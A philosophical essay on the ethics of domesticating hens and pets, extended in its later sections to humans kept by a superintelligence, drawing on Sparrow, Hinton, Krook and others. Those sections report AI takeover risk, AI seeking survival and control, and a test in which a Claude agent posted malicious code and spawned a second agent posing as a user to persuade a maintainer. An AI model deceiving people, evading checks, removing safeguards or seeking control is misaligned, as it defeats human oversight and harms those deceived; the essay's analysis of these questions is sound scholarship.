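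Allen and von Essen therefore want animals to have representatives who can challenge the rules themselves. A trustee for the hens could argue that the legal minimum of space is too small, or that keepers should not be allowed to sell birds without a hearing. The hens could not choose or dismiss their trustee. This again sounds like apartheid, with white people sincerely speaking for black people, but apartheid silenced people who could speak for themselves. Hens cannot, and neither can people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. We already accept representatives for these people, as long as others can question what the representatives say.

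By Pettit's own standard, Wissenburg seems to have the stronger argument, because humans would appoint the trustee and could abolish the post. But the same is true of trustees for severely disabled people, and we don't think it is unjust to look after them. Either good trustees are enough to prevent domination, or some domination is unavoidable and not always unjust. Either way, a hen's inability to contest decisions doesn't by itself show that keeping her is wrong. One could reply that disabled people exist whether or not anyone looks after them, whereas the keeper chose to hatch the hens. This is an objection to creating the power, and it needs a separate argument.

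### Cochrane on what liberty is for

Cochrane thinks that being unfree is not in itself bad for most animals, though it is for people. He cites the film *The Truman Show*, in which Truman Burbank lives happily without knowing that his life is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. He also imagines a slave raised to want only to serve her master. Both are content, and the slave gets what she wants, yet most of us think they would be better off free. He concludes that liberty is good for people even when it brings no extra pleasure and satisfies no extra desires. He thinks this is because people can form, revise and act on an idea of how to live, which Truman and the slave have no chance to do.

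Cochrane thinks most animals cannot do this even when they are free. He compares raising a child from birth to be a gymnast with raising a horse to be a show-jumper. The child loses the chance to choose her own life. If the trainers are gentle and the work is safe, it is less obvious that the horse loses anything, because she had no plans for her life to give up. Similarly, a well-treated dog can still pursue food, company and exercise, while a well-treated slave cannot decide what to do with her life. Cochrane is unsure whether great apes, whales and dolphins can make such choices, and suggests giving them the benefit of the doubt.

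Cochrane also rejects the idea that animals need freedom so that they can live as their species does in the wild. A stag who fights over territory may be a better specimen of his species, but the fight is not good for him if he loses and breaks a leg.

In *Animal rights without liberation*, Cochrane gives animals rights not to suffer or be killed, but no general right to liberty. On his view, the keeper's control over the fence and the eggs in version B wrongs nobody.

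Critics argue that a being can have an interest in liberty without being able to plan its life. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* holds that any being able to act has an interest in not being interfered with or dominated. According to the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), a genuinely good life is one in which someone controls her own actions, or at least nobody else controls them. Cochrane's examples of Truman and the slave cannot settle the question. Both can plan and act, so we cannot tell which ability explains our reaction.

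Schmidt argues that freedom matters even if Cochrane is right that animals don't need it for its own sake. A woman who wants to be a teacher has reason to prefer a choice of ten careers to having teaching as her only option, because she may change her mind. Freedom is even more useful when somebody else decides what options we have, since that person may not know what we want. Keepers always decide what options their hens have, and they cannot ask the hens what they want. A keeper who tries to give each hen exactly what she needs in a small pen will get some of it wrong, whereas hens in a large field with shade, dust and trees can correct many such mistakes themselves.

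Schmidt also cites a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steve Maier, who gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in one group could stop the shocks for both groups by pressing a panel. All the dogs got the same shocks, but those with the panel recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of helplessness in quite different situations. Lacking control can therefore do lasting harm beyond the immediate pain.

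Schmidt concludes that people should presume in favour of animals' freedom, but may restrict it for good reasons such as preventing suffering. On this view, the keeper in version B would have to justify her fence, and perhaps move it, but she could still keep hens.

### Healey and Pepper's three complaints

Healey and Pepper draw a much stronger conclusion in *Pets, power, and legitimacy*. They ask whether animals have a moral complaint against being in the position of a pet, not whether a particular owner is kind. Laws and customs create that position, and people could change it. They call power legitimate if those subject to it have no unanswered moral complaint against it.

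Healey and Pepper are concerned with the power to control what someone does. Owners control their animals with leads, cages and muzzles, and through training, which shapes what the animals later do. The state also makes rules, such as bans on dogs in children's play areas, that people enforce on dogs who cannot understand them. Few pets chose to be pets, and few can leave. If one adult had this much power over another, we would ask what gave her the right. Healey and Pepper think we should ask the same about pets, since power over children can be illegitimate even though they don't understand the law either.

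Healey and Pepper's first complaint concerns moral independence. Each of us has our own life to lead and is not simply available for others to use. Nobody may test homemade soap on your skin or make you chop their firewood, even if they would gain more than you would lose. Healey and Pepper derive from this principle two limits on how people can justify power.

The first is the subject-focused constraint, that only the interests of those under the power can count in its favour. Parents cannot justify their authority over a daughter by how much they love raising her. In the same way, owners cannot justify their power over a dog by their enjoyment of its company or their wish for their children to learn about love and death.

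Healey and Pepper's source constraint is meant to block the answer most owners would give, that the dog needs somebody to look after him. Under this constraint, power is not legitimate, even if its subjects need it, when the person who holds it is culpably responsible for that need. In their example, Anna pushes a child into a pond because she craves the feeling of giving orders. Three bystanders can save the child only by following Anna's instructions, because only she knows the area well enough. They have to obey her, but they can still complain about her power over them, because she created the emergency to get it. Similarly, people must look after the dogs who are already here, but cannot use those dogs' needs to defend a practice that keeps producing needy dogs.

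The second complaint is that owners' power sets back animals' interest in self-determination. Replying to Cochrane, Healey and Pepper argue that control over one's own body and surroundings is part of well-being for anyone who can act on preferences. They borrow an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which an adult decides to eat a third chocolate bar and nobody has the right to stop her. Her right to choose can't depend on knowing what is best for her, since she may not know, or on pursuing a plan of life, since none is at stake.

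Cochrane could reply that we leave small choices to adults because adults can also make large ones. We often stop a toddler, for example, from eating a third chocolate bar. A better test is someone who still has wishes but can no longer plan. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia always heads for the chair by the window, and a nurse always steers her to the one by the door because it is easier to clean. The woman forgets within a minute and is just as cheerful there. It still seems that the choice of chair should be hers, which supports Healey and Pepper, though the wrong is small.

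In an earlier paper, *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey explain how an animal could have a right to make such choices. She needs an interest in controlling some part of her life and enough competence to make decisions about it. Esther, a pig who lives in a house, can decide whether to root in the garden or lie in the sun, and whether to let people groom her. Pepper and Healey think these decisions have the same authority as a competent patient's refusal of surgery, which a surgeon may not overrule for the patient's own good. By this standard, a hen could be competent to choose where to dustbathe but not whether to stay indoors during an outbreak of bird flu.

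The third complaint is about risk. Someone with power over an animal may misunderstand or ignore its needs, or use it for her own ends. Healey and Pepper draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin's book *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). Goodin thought that dependence is not wrong in itself but becomes especially dangerous when a relationship has four features.

1. One side has much more power than the other.
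2. The weaker side needs what the relationship provides to protect its vital interests.
3. It cannot get those things anywhere else.
4. The stronger side can decide whether to provide them.

Healey and Pepper think that pet keeping has all four to a high degree and that people create the danger deliberately. As with the first complaint, the pleasure people get from pets cannot justify exposing animals to that danger.

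They conclude that people have a strong moral reason to abolish pet keeping. They mean this to apply to any future form of the practice with the same power relations, so they come close to calling pet keeping inherently unjust.

### The twenty hens and the child in the pond

Healey and Pepper write about pets, but they count chickens among the animals with all three complaints, and the keeper in version B has the same kind of power. She might say she keeps hens because she likes them, because she eats the spare eggs, and because they need her. Only the last reason counts under the subject-focused constraint. It is a good reason to keep shutting the coop at night, since a fox would otherwise get in. Under the source constraint, she must also explain why there are hens in her field who need protecting, and the answer is that she hatched them.

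But the source constraint applies only to someone who is culpable. Anna is culpable because pushing a child into a pond is obviously wrong, whatever she does next. The keeper is culpable only if it was wrong to hatch the hens. If it was not, the keeper is responsible for their needs but not to blame for them, and the constraint doesn't apply. The pond example therefore cannot show that hatching hens is wrong, because it applies to the keeper only if we already think so.

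The child was also safe before Anna came along, whereas a hen has no earlier life in which she was safe. The bystanders who complain about Anna's power could have spent the afternoon doing something else, but a hen had no alternative life. So if her life is worth living, she can complain only about the keeper's use of power after she hatches.

The constraint is more persuasive when people create a need in order to gain power, as Anna does. A breeder who selects birds that cannot manage alone, because they are easier to control, resembles Anna much more than a keeper who hatches a few hardy chicks does. The breeder is culpable because of his purpose.

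A sanctuary that rescues the breeder's hens did not create their dependence. Healey and Pepper would say that its staff, like other citizens, share some responsibility for the wider practice. But a passer-by who takes charge of the rescue after Anna runs off has done nothing to make her own power suspect.

### Parents and children

Healey and Pepper accept that the source constraint may seem to condemn parents, who also deliberately create dependent beings and then rule them for years. They reply first that we usually assume people may have children, perhaps because they have rights over their own bodies and reproduction, and somebody then has to control the children. We cannot likewise assume that people may breed dogs, because nobody breeds a dog by exercising a right over her own body. Healey and Pepper think we should instead compare pet keeping with a world without pets, where nobody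 would need to control them.

This shows that a right to have children doesn't include a right to breed dogs. But lacking a special right to do something doesn't make it wrong, and the pond argument works only if breeding is wrong. The comparison with a world without pets also cannot show that control makes any particular dog worse off, because that world would have no pet dogs to control.

Their second reply is that good parents try to make their power unnecessary, while owners expect to keep theirs for the animal's whole life. Francione makes the same point about lifelong dependence, and the same answer applies. When a child's disability means that he will always need care, his parents don't lose their authority at eighteen, but we expect them to give him as much control as he can use.

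The comparison also suggests a reform. Healey and Pepper cite the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children should not depend more than they need to. She wants every child to form lasting relationships with adults other than their parents, so that parents have no "monopoly of care". Something similar is possible for animals. As a student in Santiago de Chile, Schmidt knew a dog called Tommy. A family on Schmidt's street fed him, but he came and went as he pleased, visited other neighbours and barked at passing cars. The table applies Goodin's four features to the hens, a child and Tommy.

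| Goodin's feature | Hen in version B | Young child | Tommy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large imbalance of power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs what the relationship provides | Yes | Yes | In part |
| No other source | Yes | Usually not, since relatives and the state can step in | No, he knew several households |
| Stronger side decides whether to provide | Yes, within welfare law | Only in part, since the law requires care | Each household decides for itself |

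The keeper could make the hens' position more like the child's by arranging a second home for them and letting a trustee move them there if she neglects them. Goodin thought the four features together made dependence acutely dangerous. The keeper cannot remove the first two, the imbalance of power and the hens' need for care, but she can do a lot about the third and fourth.

### An inherited practice

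Healey and Pepper defend comparing today's owners with Anna, even though none of them turned wolves into dogs. They give the example of men born in Britain or America in the early nineteenth century, who did not invent the laws that put women under men's power but could still uphold or challenge them. In the same way, breeders, owners, legislators and voters all help decide whether pet keeping continues, though they don't all share the blame equally.

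This is a good answer to the excuse that domestication began long ago. But most opponents of those laws wanted to reform marriage, not end it. Healey and Pepper could reply that a wife can herself use rights to property, wages and divorce, while a dog cannot. So whether pet keeping can be reformed depends largely on whether an animal can have a real way to leave.

### Free-roaming animals

Healey and Pepper doubt that reform could work without ending pet keeping as we know it. People want to choose their pets, live with them and have them obey, and all of this requires power that better food and longer walks would not reduce.

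Some animals live with people on different terms. In *The ethics of pets*, Salkeld (2024) describes a cat who turned up at a guesthouse in Malaysia. After three weeks he still had no name, but the owners fed him and took him to the vet. Salkeld reports that many people in Turkey have a tab at the vet for stray cats who choose to live with them, and calls this the free-roaming model. The cats may still need help, but they have some choice about who gives it.

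Healey and Pepper object only to relationships in which an institution gives humans extensive power over animals. They might well accept the Malaysian cat's arrangement with people. If so, domesticated animals and people could go on living near each other without pet keeping, as long as enough of the animals could manage that way.

More freedom would make some domesticated animals less subject to anyone's power but also less safe. A quarter of outdoor kittens die before they are six months old, according to Humane Society figures that Salkeld cites, and others live with hunger and disease. Cats also kill native wildlife, which is why the Australian Capital Territory doesn't allow them outside without a leash. A meat chicken who can barely walk would do much worse than the cats. We cannot ask cats whether they would prefer more freedom with less safety, and it is not clear that all of them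 would.

Free roaming would not end control over breeding either, since a town that lets its cats roam will probably have to sterilise many of them. Healey and Pepper, like Cassegrain, think such control is unavoidable wherever people live with these animals, which weakens the complaint that abolition would be coercive. They leave open how to end pet keeping.

### Animals who want to stay

Pepper and Healey put their case to a general audience in *The unjust power dynamics of pet ownership*, and one reader replied, "My cat owns me." The reply is a joke, but many pets do get their way about meals and chairs, and many seem to want their owners' company. If a dog would choose to live with his owner anyway, her power over him may not seem to thwart his will.

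*Interspecies Justice* offers a way to take such preferences seriously. Pepper and Healey argue that an animal can assent to something by willingly going along with it, and dissent by resisting. So people may groom Esther when she leans into the brush, but should stop when she walks away. Pepper and Healey deny that animals can consent, because consent changes what others are permitted to do, and animals don't understand permissions.

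A dog can assent to being groomed without assenting to living in the house. We can tell whether he assents to the whole arrangement only if he has somewhere else to go. Tommy had somewhere else to go, and he still liked to walk Schmidt home from the top of the street. This is only one dog, but his behavior is better evidence of assent than the affection of a dog who has never had another option.

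Power can also produce preferences. Cochrane's contented slave wants to serve because her upbringing taught her to, and breeders have spent generations making dogs fond of people. But nobody thinks less of a child's love for her parents because she depends on them. If a dog's fondness makes his life go well and nobody uses it against him, it seems a good reason to let him stay, though a weaker reason to breed more dogs like him.

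In *The magpies*, Pepper and Healey (2024) draw on their relationship with two magpies to reject the view that, because keepers can meet all their needs, domesticated animals are simply better off than animals who live near humans but fend for themselves. In their view, domestication unjustifiably limits animals' ability to run their own lives, so good care cannot fully make up for it. A magpie decides where to spend her day, but on a cold night without food she may be worse off than a hen in a warm coop. Which life is better probably depends on the individual bird and how harsh the winter is.

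### Whether membership could make the power legitimate

Donaldson and Kymlicka would make domesticated animals members of a shared society, and Kymlicka (2022) argues in *Membership Rights for Animals* that the idea of membership can guide legal and political reform. Many political philosophers think a state's power over its citizens can be legitimate because the state belongs to its citizens. Perhaps membership could also make human power over animals legitimate.

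Pepper and Healey (2023), in *Domestication and the Problem of Human Tyranny*, deny this. They argue that animals cannot take up the internal perspective of a member. For example, a woman who votes against a tax and loses may still regard the law as hers, because she sees herself as one of the people who made it and can try to change it. A hen shut indoors under a disease-control law cannot see the law that way, even if she is officially a citizen, and experiences it only as a closed door.

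This is a good objection to the claim that calling hens citizens makes our power over them legitimate. But, like Grandjean's objection to animal citizenship, it would also apply to some people with severe disabilities. Unless the state's power over these people is also illegitimate, something else must justify it, such as the benefit to them and the fact that others will defend their interests. Pepper and Healey would say that this doesn't justify creating more animals who need to be ruled. They may be right, but then the decisive objection is again to breeding them.

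Cochrane suggests that legitimacy depends partly on whether the human members of a society feel enough solidarity with its animals to make sacrifices for them. This would help, since voters who care about hens are more likely to pay for inspectors. But solidarity is an attitude of the people in charge, and a kind master can have it too.

### Interspecies freedom

*Interspecies Freedom* (Canavan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Lund University, tries to describe what freedom with animals would be like, whereas most of this literature describes what it would be freedom from. It draws on photographs of animals in farms and other industries and on interviews with animal advocates. Canavan argues that people have long treated freedom as limited in supply, so that humans are free partly because animals are not. The freedom to eat what one likes, for example, includes the freedom to have animals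 killed.

Canavan instead proposes a relationship in which humans and animals can flourish without domination. People would recognise animals as subjects with claims of their own, accept that humans and animals depend on each other, and expand what animals can do and decide. On this view, dependence is compatible with freedom, whereas Healey and Pepper see dependence mainly as a source of risk.

The dissertation opens with Canavan's cat, Gustav, coming home from his second walk of the morning and being let in. He sometimes stays with other people in the neighbourhood, and could choose any day not to come home. Swedish law requires cats to have daily care and contact with people, and courts there have sided with free-roaming cats against neighbours who complained. Canavan admits that cats like Gustav kill a great many birds and small mammals.

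Gustav is still not quite free by Pettit's test, because Canavan could shut the window. But he has other homes to go to and some legal protection, so Canavan has much less power over him than an owner has over a cat in a locked flat. We could give the hens in version B something similar by opening the gate to a neighbour's field, appointing a trustee and forbidding the keeper to sell them. They would then have some real choice about where to live and with whom, though the keeper would still decide which eggs hatch.

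## What each theory says about humans kept by a superintelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined people in much the same position as the hens. He said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) quotes the remark from *Life* magazine.

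Minsky was describing what people now call a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that in November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

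Minsky thought people would be lucky if a superintelligence kept them as pets, since it might do much worse to them. But if having power over an animal can wrong it even when it is well kept, then people kept as pets might have a complaint even if they were lucky.

### Sparrow on friendly machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow took up Minsky's remark in 2023. He argues that even a friendly superintelligence, one that goes on caring about human interests, would be a disaster, because people would be its slaves. Many people who fear superintelligence hope to make it friendly in this sense.

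1. People are free only if nobody dominates them, which on Pettit's definition means that nobody has the power to interfere with them at will.
2. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. So it could interfere with people at will, however kindly it behaved.
4. So people who lived under it would not be free.

Sparrow takes step 2 from the writers he criticises. They want a friendly machine because they think nobody could restrain an unfriendly one.

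Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it. On this view, a superintelligence that would impose a curfew only for our own good would still be a dictator. Its defenders might reply that it would ask people what they wanted and carry out their decision, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow thinks this reply has some merit, but that citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

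A stronger guarantee would be that the machine will never want to harm people. Sparrow replies that it could still harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case stretches republican ideas about freedom to their limits. People would be free only if the machine were unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would be a genuine agent. Making its aims permanent would also make permanent any mistake it made about what is good for us.

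The reply that the machine "still could" seems the most doubtful part of the argument. In most countries soldiers could seize power if they all wanted to, but we don't usually call their fellow citizens slaves. Sparrow might answer that soldiers depend on other people for food and pay, and that some would refuse to fire on their neighbours, whereas a superintelligence with its own factories and power stations would need nobody.

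Sparrow's argument also applies more easily to people than to hens, because people would know what the machine could do to them. Pettit thinks free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people would instead try to please the machine, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would struggle to plan while wondering how it might react.

### Whether people could contest or limit it

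Step 2 doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence, which concerns how well a machine thinks, not how much power it has. Suppose a superintelligence can only make proposals, a parliament votes on them, courts can strike them down, and engineers can switch the machine off. As long as these checks work, the machine doesn't dominate anyone.

Hinton thinks they would not work. In *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports his view that such systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Field describes Christiano's example of what AI agents already do, which supports this view. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When people got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and tried to persuade the code's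 maintainer that the request was reasonable. That agent was far from superintelligent. A court would do little to restrain a machine that could persuade the judges of anything.

Engineers might instead build limits into the machine. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests this in a tiny simulated world. A "child" network can either earn rewards from its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game, or bring water to someone thirsty. A "mother" network teaches it which actions are acceptable and then leaves. After that, a veto removes unacceptable actions from the options before the child chooses.

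The veto works better than a discount. Suppose, with invented figures, that bringing water is worth 10 to the child and the game is worth 12. A discount that halves the game's value when someone is thirsty reduces it to 6, so the child brings water. But if the game's value grows to 30, it still counts for 15 and the child keeps playing. Under a veto, the child brings water no matter how much the game is worth. In 486 test episodes, networks with a protected veto did no avoidable harm.

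A machine like this might still want to do harm but could not act on it, a possibility largely missing from Sparrow's argument. However, the guarantee holds only while nobody tampers with the veto. A superintelligence might be able to remove it, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it. The simulated world also has only twenty-seven kinds of situation. And a machine that never lets anyone go thirsty could still decide where everyone lives. To prevent domination, the veto would have to protect people's power to overrule the machine as well as their health.

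Sparrow therefore seems right about a superintelligence that nobody can restrain, but he has not shown that every superintelligence would be impossible to restrain. He concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence. Someone who thinks checks are possible could accept the weaker conclusion that nobody should build one before knowing how people would overrule it.

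### The case for being looked after

Hinton agrees with Sparrow that people would not stay in control, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference in August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton thinks any smart AI will soon try to stay alive and get more control. He argues that people cannot win a struggle for dominance against it, so they should build in "maternal instincts" that make it care about them. He said a baby's control over its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

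In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton accepted that people would be the babies and expected the leaders of technology companies to dislike the idea. He thought a caring AI would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts to make life easier. In the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, he said it could also protect people from AI systems that don't care about them. He still held this view in October 2026, when he proposed at the Starmus festival on Tenerife that AI should be a mother rather than an obedient assistant (Magdaleno 2026, *KI als Mutter*). That month he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

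The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. TechCentral.ie adds that a simulation does not guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change. The worry about incentives is more important. A baby needs its mother to keep feeding it, and if a machine fed people reliably for centuries, its lack of hormones would matter little to them. Balogh's veto shows that care can survive a change of incentives in a small world, but nobody has shown this for a system able to redesign itself.

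Two other critics reject the relationship itself. Egan reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it the wrong way to frame the problem, because nobody should have to give up their dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI company, prefers collaborative relationships between people and AI.

The comparison with mothers also gives humans less power than Hinton wants, because a baby influences its mother without controlling her. It can get her out of bed, but it can't choose where the family lives. Hinton noted that mothers feel social pressure as well as instinct. Relatives, doctors and courts can step in when a mother fails, and it isn't clear who would do this if a superintelligence failed. People under Hinton's AI would also never outgrow their dependence, so they would be more like Francione's dogs than like children.

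People could also make their dependence safe by keeping the role of breeder. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that people decide which AI systems to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs may mate, and will favour friendly ones. A docile superintelligence could then guard us against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and armies to favour selfish systems instead. The comparison with dogs is not entirely reassuring either, since Human Progress concedes that dogs still bite occasionally and, unlike a superintelligence, a dog is much weaker than its owner.

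### A guardian who knows better

Krook thinks a superintelligence would ruin people's lives even if it acted entirely in their interests. The better its decisions became, the more people would lose by making their own, so they would let it choose their jobs, partners and dinners, and then lose the ability to choose. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. This is only weak evidence of lost skills, since people may sensibly think less about tasks that a machine does well.

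Krook's main comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs. For thirteen years, Britney Spears's father controlled her money, her work and whether she could marry, even though she was giving concerts around the world. Krook thinks a superintelligence could put all humans in this position for their own good, and says this would be justified because people would make worse decisions than the superintelligence.

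Courts appoint a guardian when a person can't manage their own affairs, not merely when someone else would decide better. A neighbour who could manage our money better than we do has no right to take it over. Likewise, the arrival of a more competent superintelligence would not by itself make people incompetent.

Krook also considers the case for handing over decisions. An insurance study found that Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, so perhaps people should stop driving. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because it is raining. That car has taken over the choice of how to spend your evening, whereas if a car only steers, you still choose the destination and can take a bus next time. Krook's claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy therefore seems too strong. Giving up some decisions can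 be reasonable, especially if we can take them back.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) compares a superintelligence to a shepherd, who looks after a flock but also controls it and sometimes kills some of the animals. In the proposed "Shepherd Test", an AI has to care for weaker agents, control them, use them for its own purposes and morally justify what it does. Bouneffouf and colleagues hope that an AI that passed would see the danger of "domesticating" humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their freedom, and avoid it.

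Passing the test would not show this, because the formal version requires high scores for control, for using others and for self-preservation, but only a moderate score for care. A machine that treated people the way a thoughtful pig farmer treats pigs could pass. The test may measure whether an AI can domesticate us, but a safe AI would also have to decide against doing so.

### Eight billion people

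Suppose a superintelligence takes over running the world. It keeps eight billion people healthy and content, most of them live to a hundred, and it never kills anyone. But it makes the laws and decides where people may live and travel. It listens to complaints and then does what it thinks best. It also decides who may have children, and allows about eighty million births a year to keep the population steady. Human Progress defines domestication as control over reproduction, and by that definition these people are domesticated.

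Sparrow has applied the republican argument to superintelligence, and Krook the guardianship model. The other conclusions in this section are inferences from each theory's claims about animals, and the philosophers who hold those theories might reject some of these inferences.

The larger argument does little to justify the superintelligence's control over people. It could tell a young woman that she exists only because it allowed her parents to have a child, and she might be glad that it did. But it can still choose whether to let her move to another city, and the permission it gave her parents doesn't justify refusing her. People born before the takeover don't owe their existence to its permission at all.

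The superintelligence does very well by the Farm Animal Welfare Council's standards. Its people are free from hunger, discomfort, disease and fear, and they have plenty to interest them. They may not be free to express normal behaviour, however, because people normally decide how to live by arguing among themselves. Rollin could call this part of the human telos. But a machine that controls births could let people who dislike arguing have more children. Ten generations of this would take about three hundred years, and schooling could work faster. A welfarist who judged only by how people felt would then have no objection.

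The dispute about painless killing matters even though this keeper kills nobody. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person has 10 units of welfare a year, and that the food and energy that support one person could instead support three simpler creatures with 5 units each. Eight billion people would have 80 billion units a year, and their replacements would have 120 billion. On the total view, the superintelligence should replace us, and it could do so without violence by preventing all further births and waiting a century. On the prior-existence view, the new creatures' happiness doesn't count in favour of this plan, and people's wish to have children counts against it.

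If the superintelligence did consider killing people, McMahan's time-relative account would protect them better than it protects hens, because people have stronger psychological links to their own futures. Our interest in living doesn't weaken because another being has a stronger one, though a machine that remembered ten thousand years in perfect detail might consider our links weak.

On Regan's theory, the superintelligence wrongs people if it treats them as a resource, for instance by keeping them for research. If it wants nothing from them, he would have fewer grounds to object. Francione objects to dependence as well as use. His proposal for dogs, applied unchanged to humans, implies that the superintelligence should look after everyone now alive and prevent all further births, so humanity would die out.

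Care ethicists are the most likely to sympathise with Hinton, since they think a relationship between unequals can be good. But they also recognise that care can be corrupt, as a superintelligence's would be if people could never get it to change its plans to its own disadvantage. Suppose a town refuses to move to make way for a power station the superintelligence wants to build. Its care looks genuine if it builds the station elsewhere at a higher cost, but not if it sends counsellors to make the townspeople feel better about moving.

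Donaldson and Kymlicka would want people to be full members of any society they shared with the superintelligence, with a home, representation and a part in making the rules. For example, the superintelligence might let each town decide where to put its parks. Bauböck's doubt about animal politics applies here too, because the superintelligence would still control how much authority the towns had.

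As described, the world is closest to the refuge model of a sanctuary, with its kind staff and fixed routine. A community like Botton Village would be better, because people would have useful work, dangerous mountains to climb, and carers who were also neighbours, though it is unclear whether a superintelligence can be a neighbour. The sanctuaries also suggest a way to find out whether people want to be there. The superintelligence could set aside a territory that it doesn't govern, supply it with the same food and medicine, and see who moves. Without the medicine, the test would be unfair, because people might come back only to get it.

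Under Healey and Pepper's constraints, only people's own interests could justify the superintelligence's power, and it could not appeal to needs it was to blame for. If it took over the farms and hospitals and let human skills decay to make itself indispensable, it would resemble Anna at the pond. If it stepped in after a war had destroyed the harvests, it would resemble the passer-by who takes over the rescue. Even then, people could complain of the risk, because all four features that Goodin thought made dependence dangerous would be present and nobody could move people to another keeper.

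### How people differ from hens

Unlike domesticated animals, people can speak, argue and plan their whole lives. They also lived without a keeper before, and some of them would have built the superintelligence that keeps them. These differences change several of the theories' conclusions.

| Theory | If people are just like the hens | Given the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Good husbandry | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless self-government is part of welfare |
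| Cochrane on liberty | Acceptable, since nobody kills them | Wrong |
| Total view | People are replaceable | Still replaceable, but at a higher cost |
| Abolitionism | Care for the living and prevent births | End the keeping and let people have children |
| Care ethics | Acceptable if protest can change the keeper's plans | The same test, but easier to apply |
| Co-citizenship | Membership, with others to interpret | Self-government, or membership without interpreters |
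| Healey and Pepper | A complaint about control and risk | A stronger complaint about control |
| Republicanism, as Sparrow applies it | Domination | Domination that people know about |

Speech makes it much harder for a keeper to misread the people it keeps. Krook recalls that defenders of American slavery described slaves as happy, and that visitors from the North thought they looked happy because they sang at work. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. A hen cannot correct her keeper in this way. Spears, like Douglass, could speak for herself. She told a judge in 2021 that she wanted her life back, and her conservatorship ended that year.

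Wissenburg's point that animals cannot contest what we decide doesn't apply to people, who can speak and vote. A hen couldn't use a say in the law if her keeper offered one, but people can and value having it, so a superintelligence that ignored a referendum would be denying them something. Speech also makes people easier to manipulate than hens. A superintelligence could probably find an argument, a song or a friend to persuade each of us to welcome the limits it set, and our agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

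Cochrane accepts control over most animals because they lack the capacity to plan a life. People have that capacity, so by his reasoning it is wrong to control them, and the eight billion are in the position of the contented slave he describes. Krook says that such people are not really happy, but the objection holds even if they are, because they have still lost the chance to run their own lives.

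On Cochrane's view, people have an interest in freedom because they can plan their lives, even if a superintelligence finds their plans as simple as we find a hen's. Still, it is a little suspicious that humans have drawn the line just below themselves. A superintelligence could choose an ability that only it has and draw the line above us. We would want it to show why that ability matters to an interest in freedom, and critics ask Cochrane, on behalf of hens, to show why planning does.

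Humans' earlier independence changes what abolitionism implies more than it changes the other theories. Francione would stop breeding dogs because he thinks they can never live without people, but humans lived without a superintelligence for their whole history. Abolitionists should therefore want to end humans' dependence rather than stop humans from reproducing. The superintelligence would return control of births, movement and law to people, perhaps over some years so that they could relearn how to run hospitals and power stations.

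This answer also applies to people born after the takeover. Unlike a modern meat chicken, a woman born under the superintelligence has a body that doesn't need a keeper, and she could live as freely as her great-grandmother did if the machine let her. She depends on the machine because skills have been lost and because it controls the world around her, and both are reversible. If the machine spent centuries choosing which people had children, human bodies might come to need a keeper too. Control of births is therefore the most dangerous of its three powers, because it could eventually make the other two impossible to give up.

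Because people are independent before the takeover, Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory would also place them closer to wild animals, which it treats as self-governing, than to the domesticated animals it treats as citizens. A superintelligence that followed *Zoopolis* would leave people alone or help only in ways that left them in charge. It would offer them membership only if they could no longer govern themselves.

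It is less clear whether humans would have a weaker complaint because they built their keeper without being forced to. A few thousand engineers and investors would have built it, and they have no more authority to give up everyone else's freedom than Budiansky's wolves had to agree to domestication on behalf of pugs. People born later would have had no say.

Under the source constraint, the company that built the superintelligence may also be culpable. The superintelligence did not choose to exist, so it may not be to blame for a dependence that its makers created before it could act. If the company's directors knew that everyone would come to depend on the machine and hoped to profit from that, they would be more like Anna than the machine is, and could not defend their power by pointing out how badly people needed the machine.

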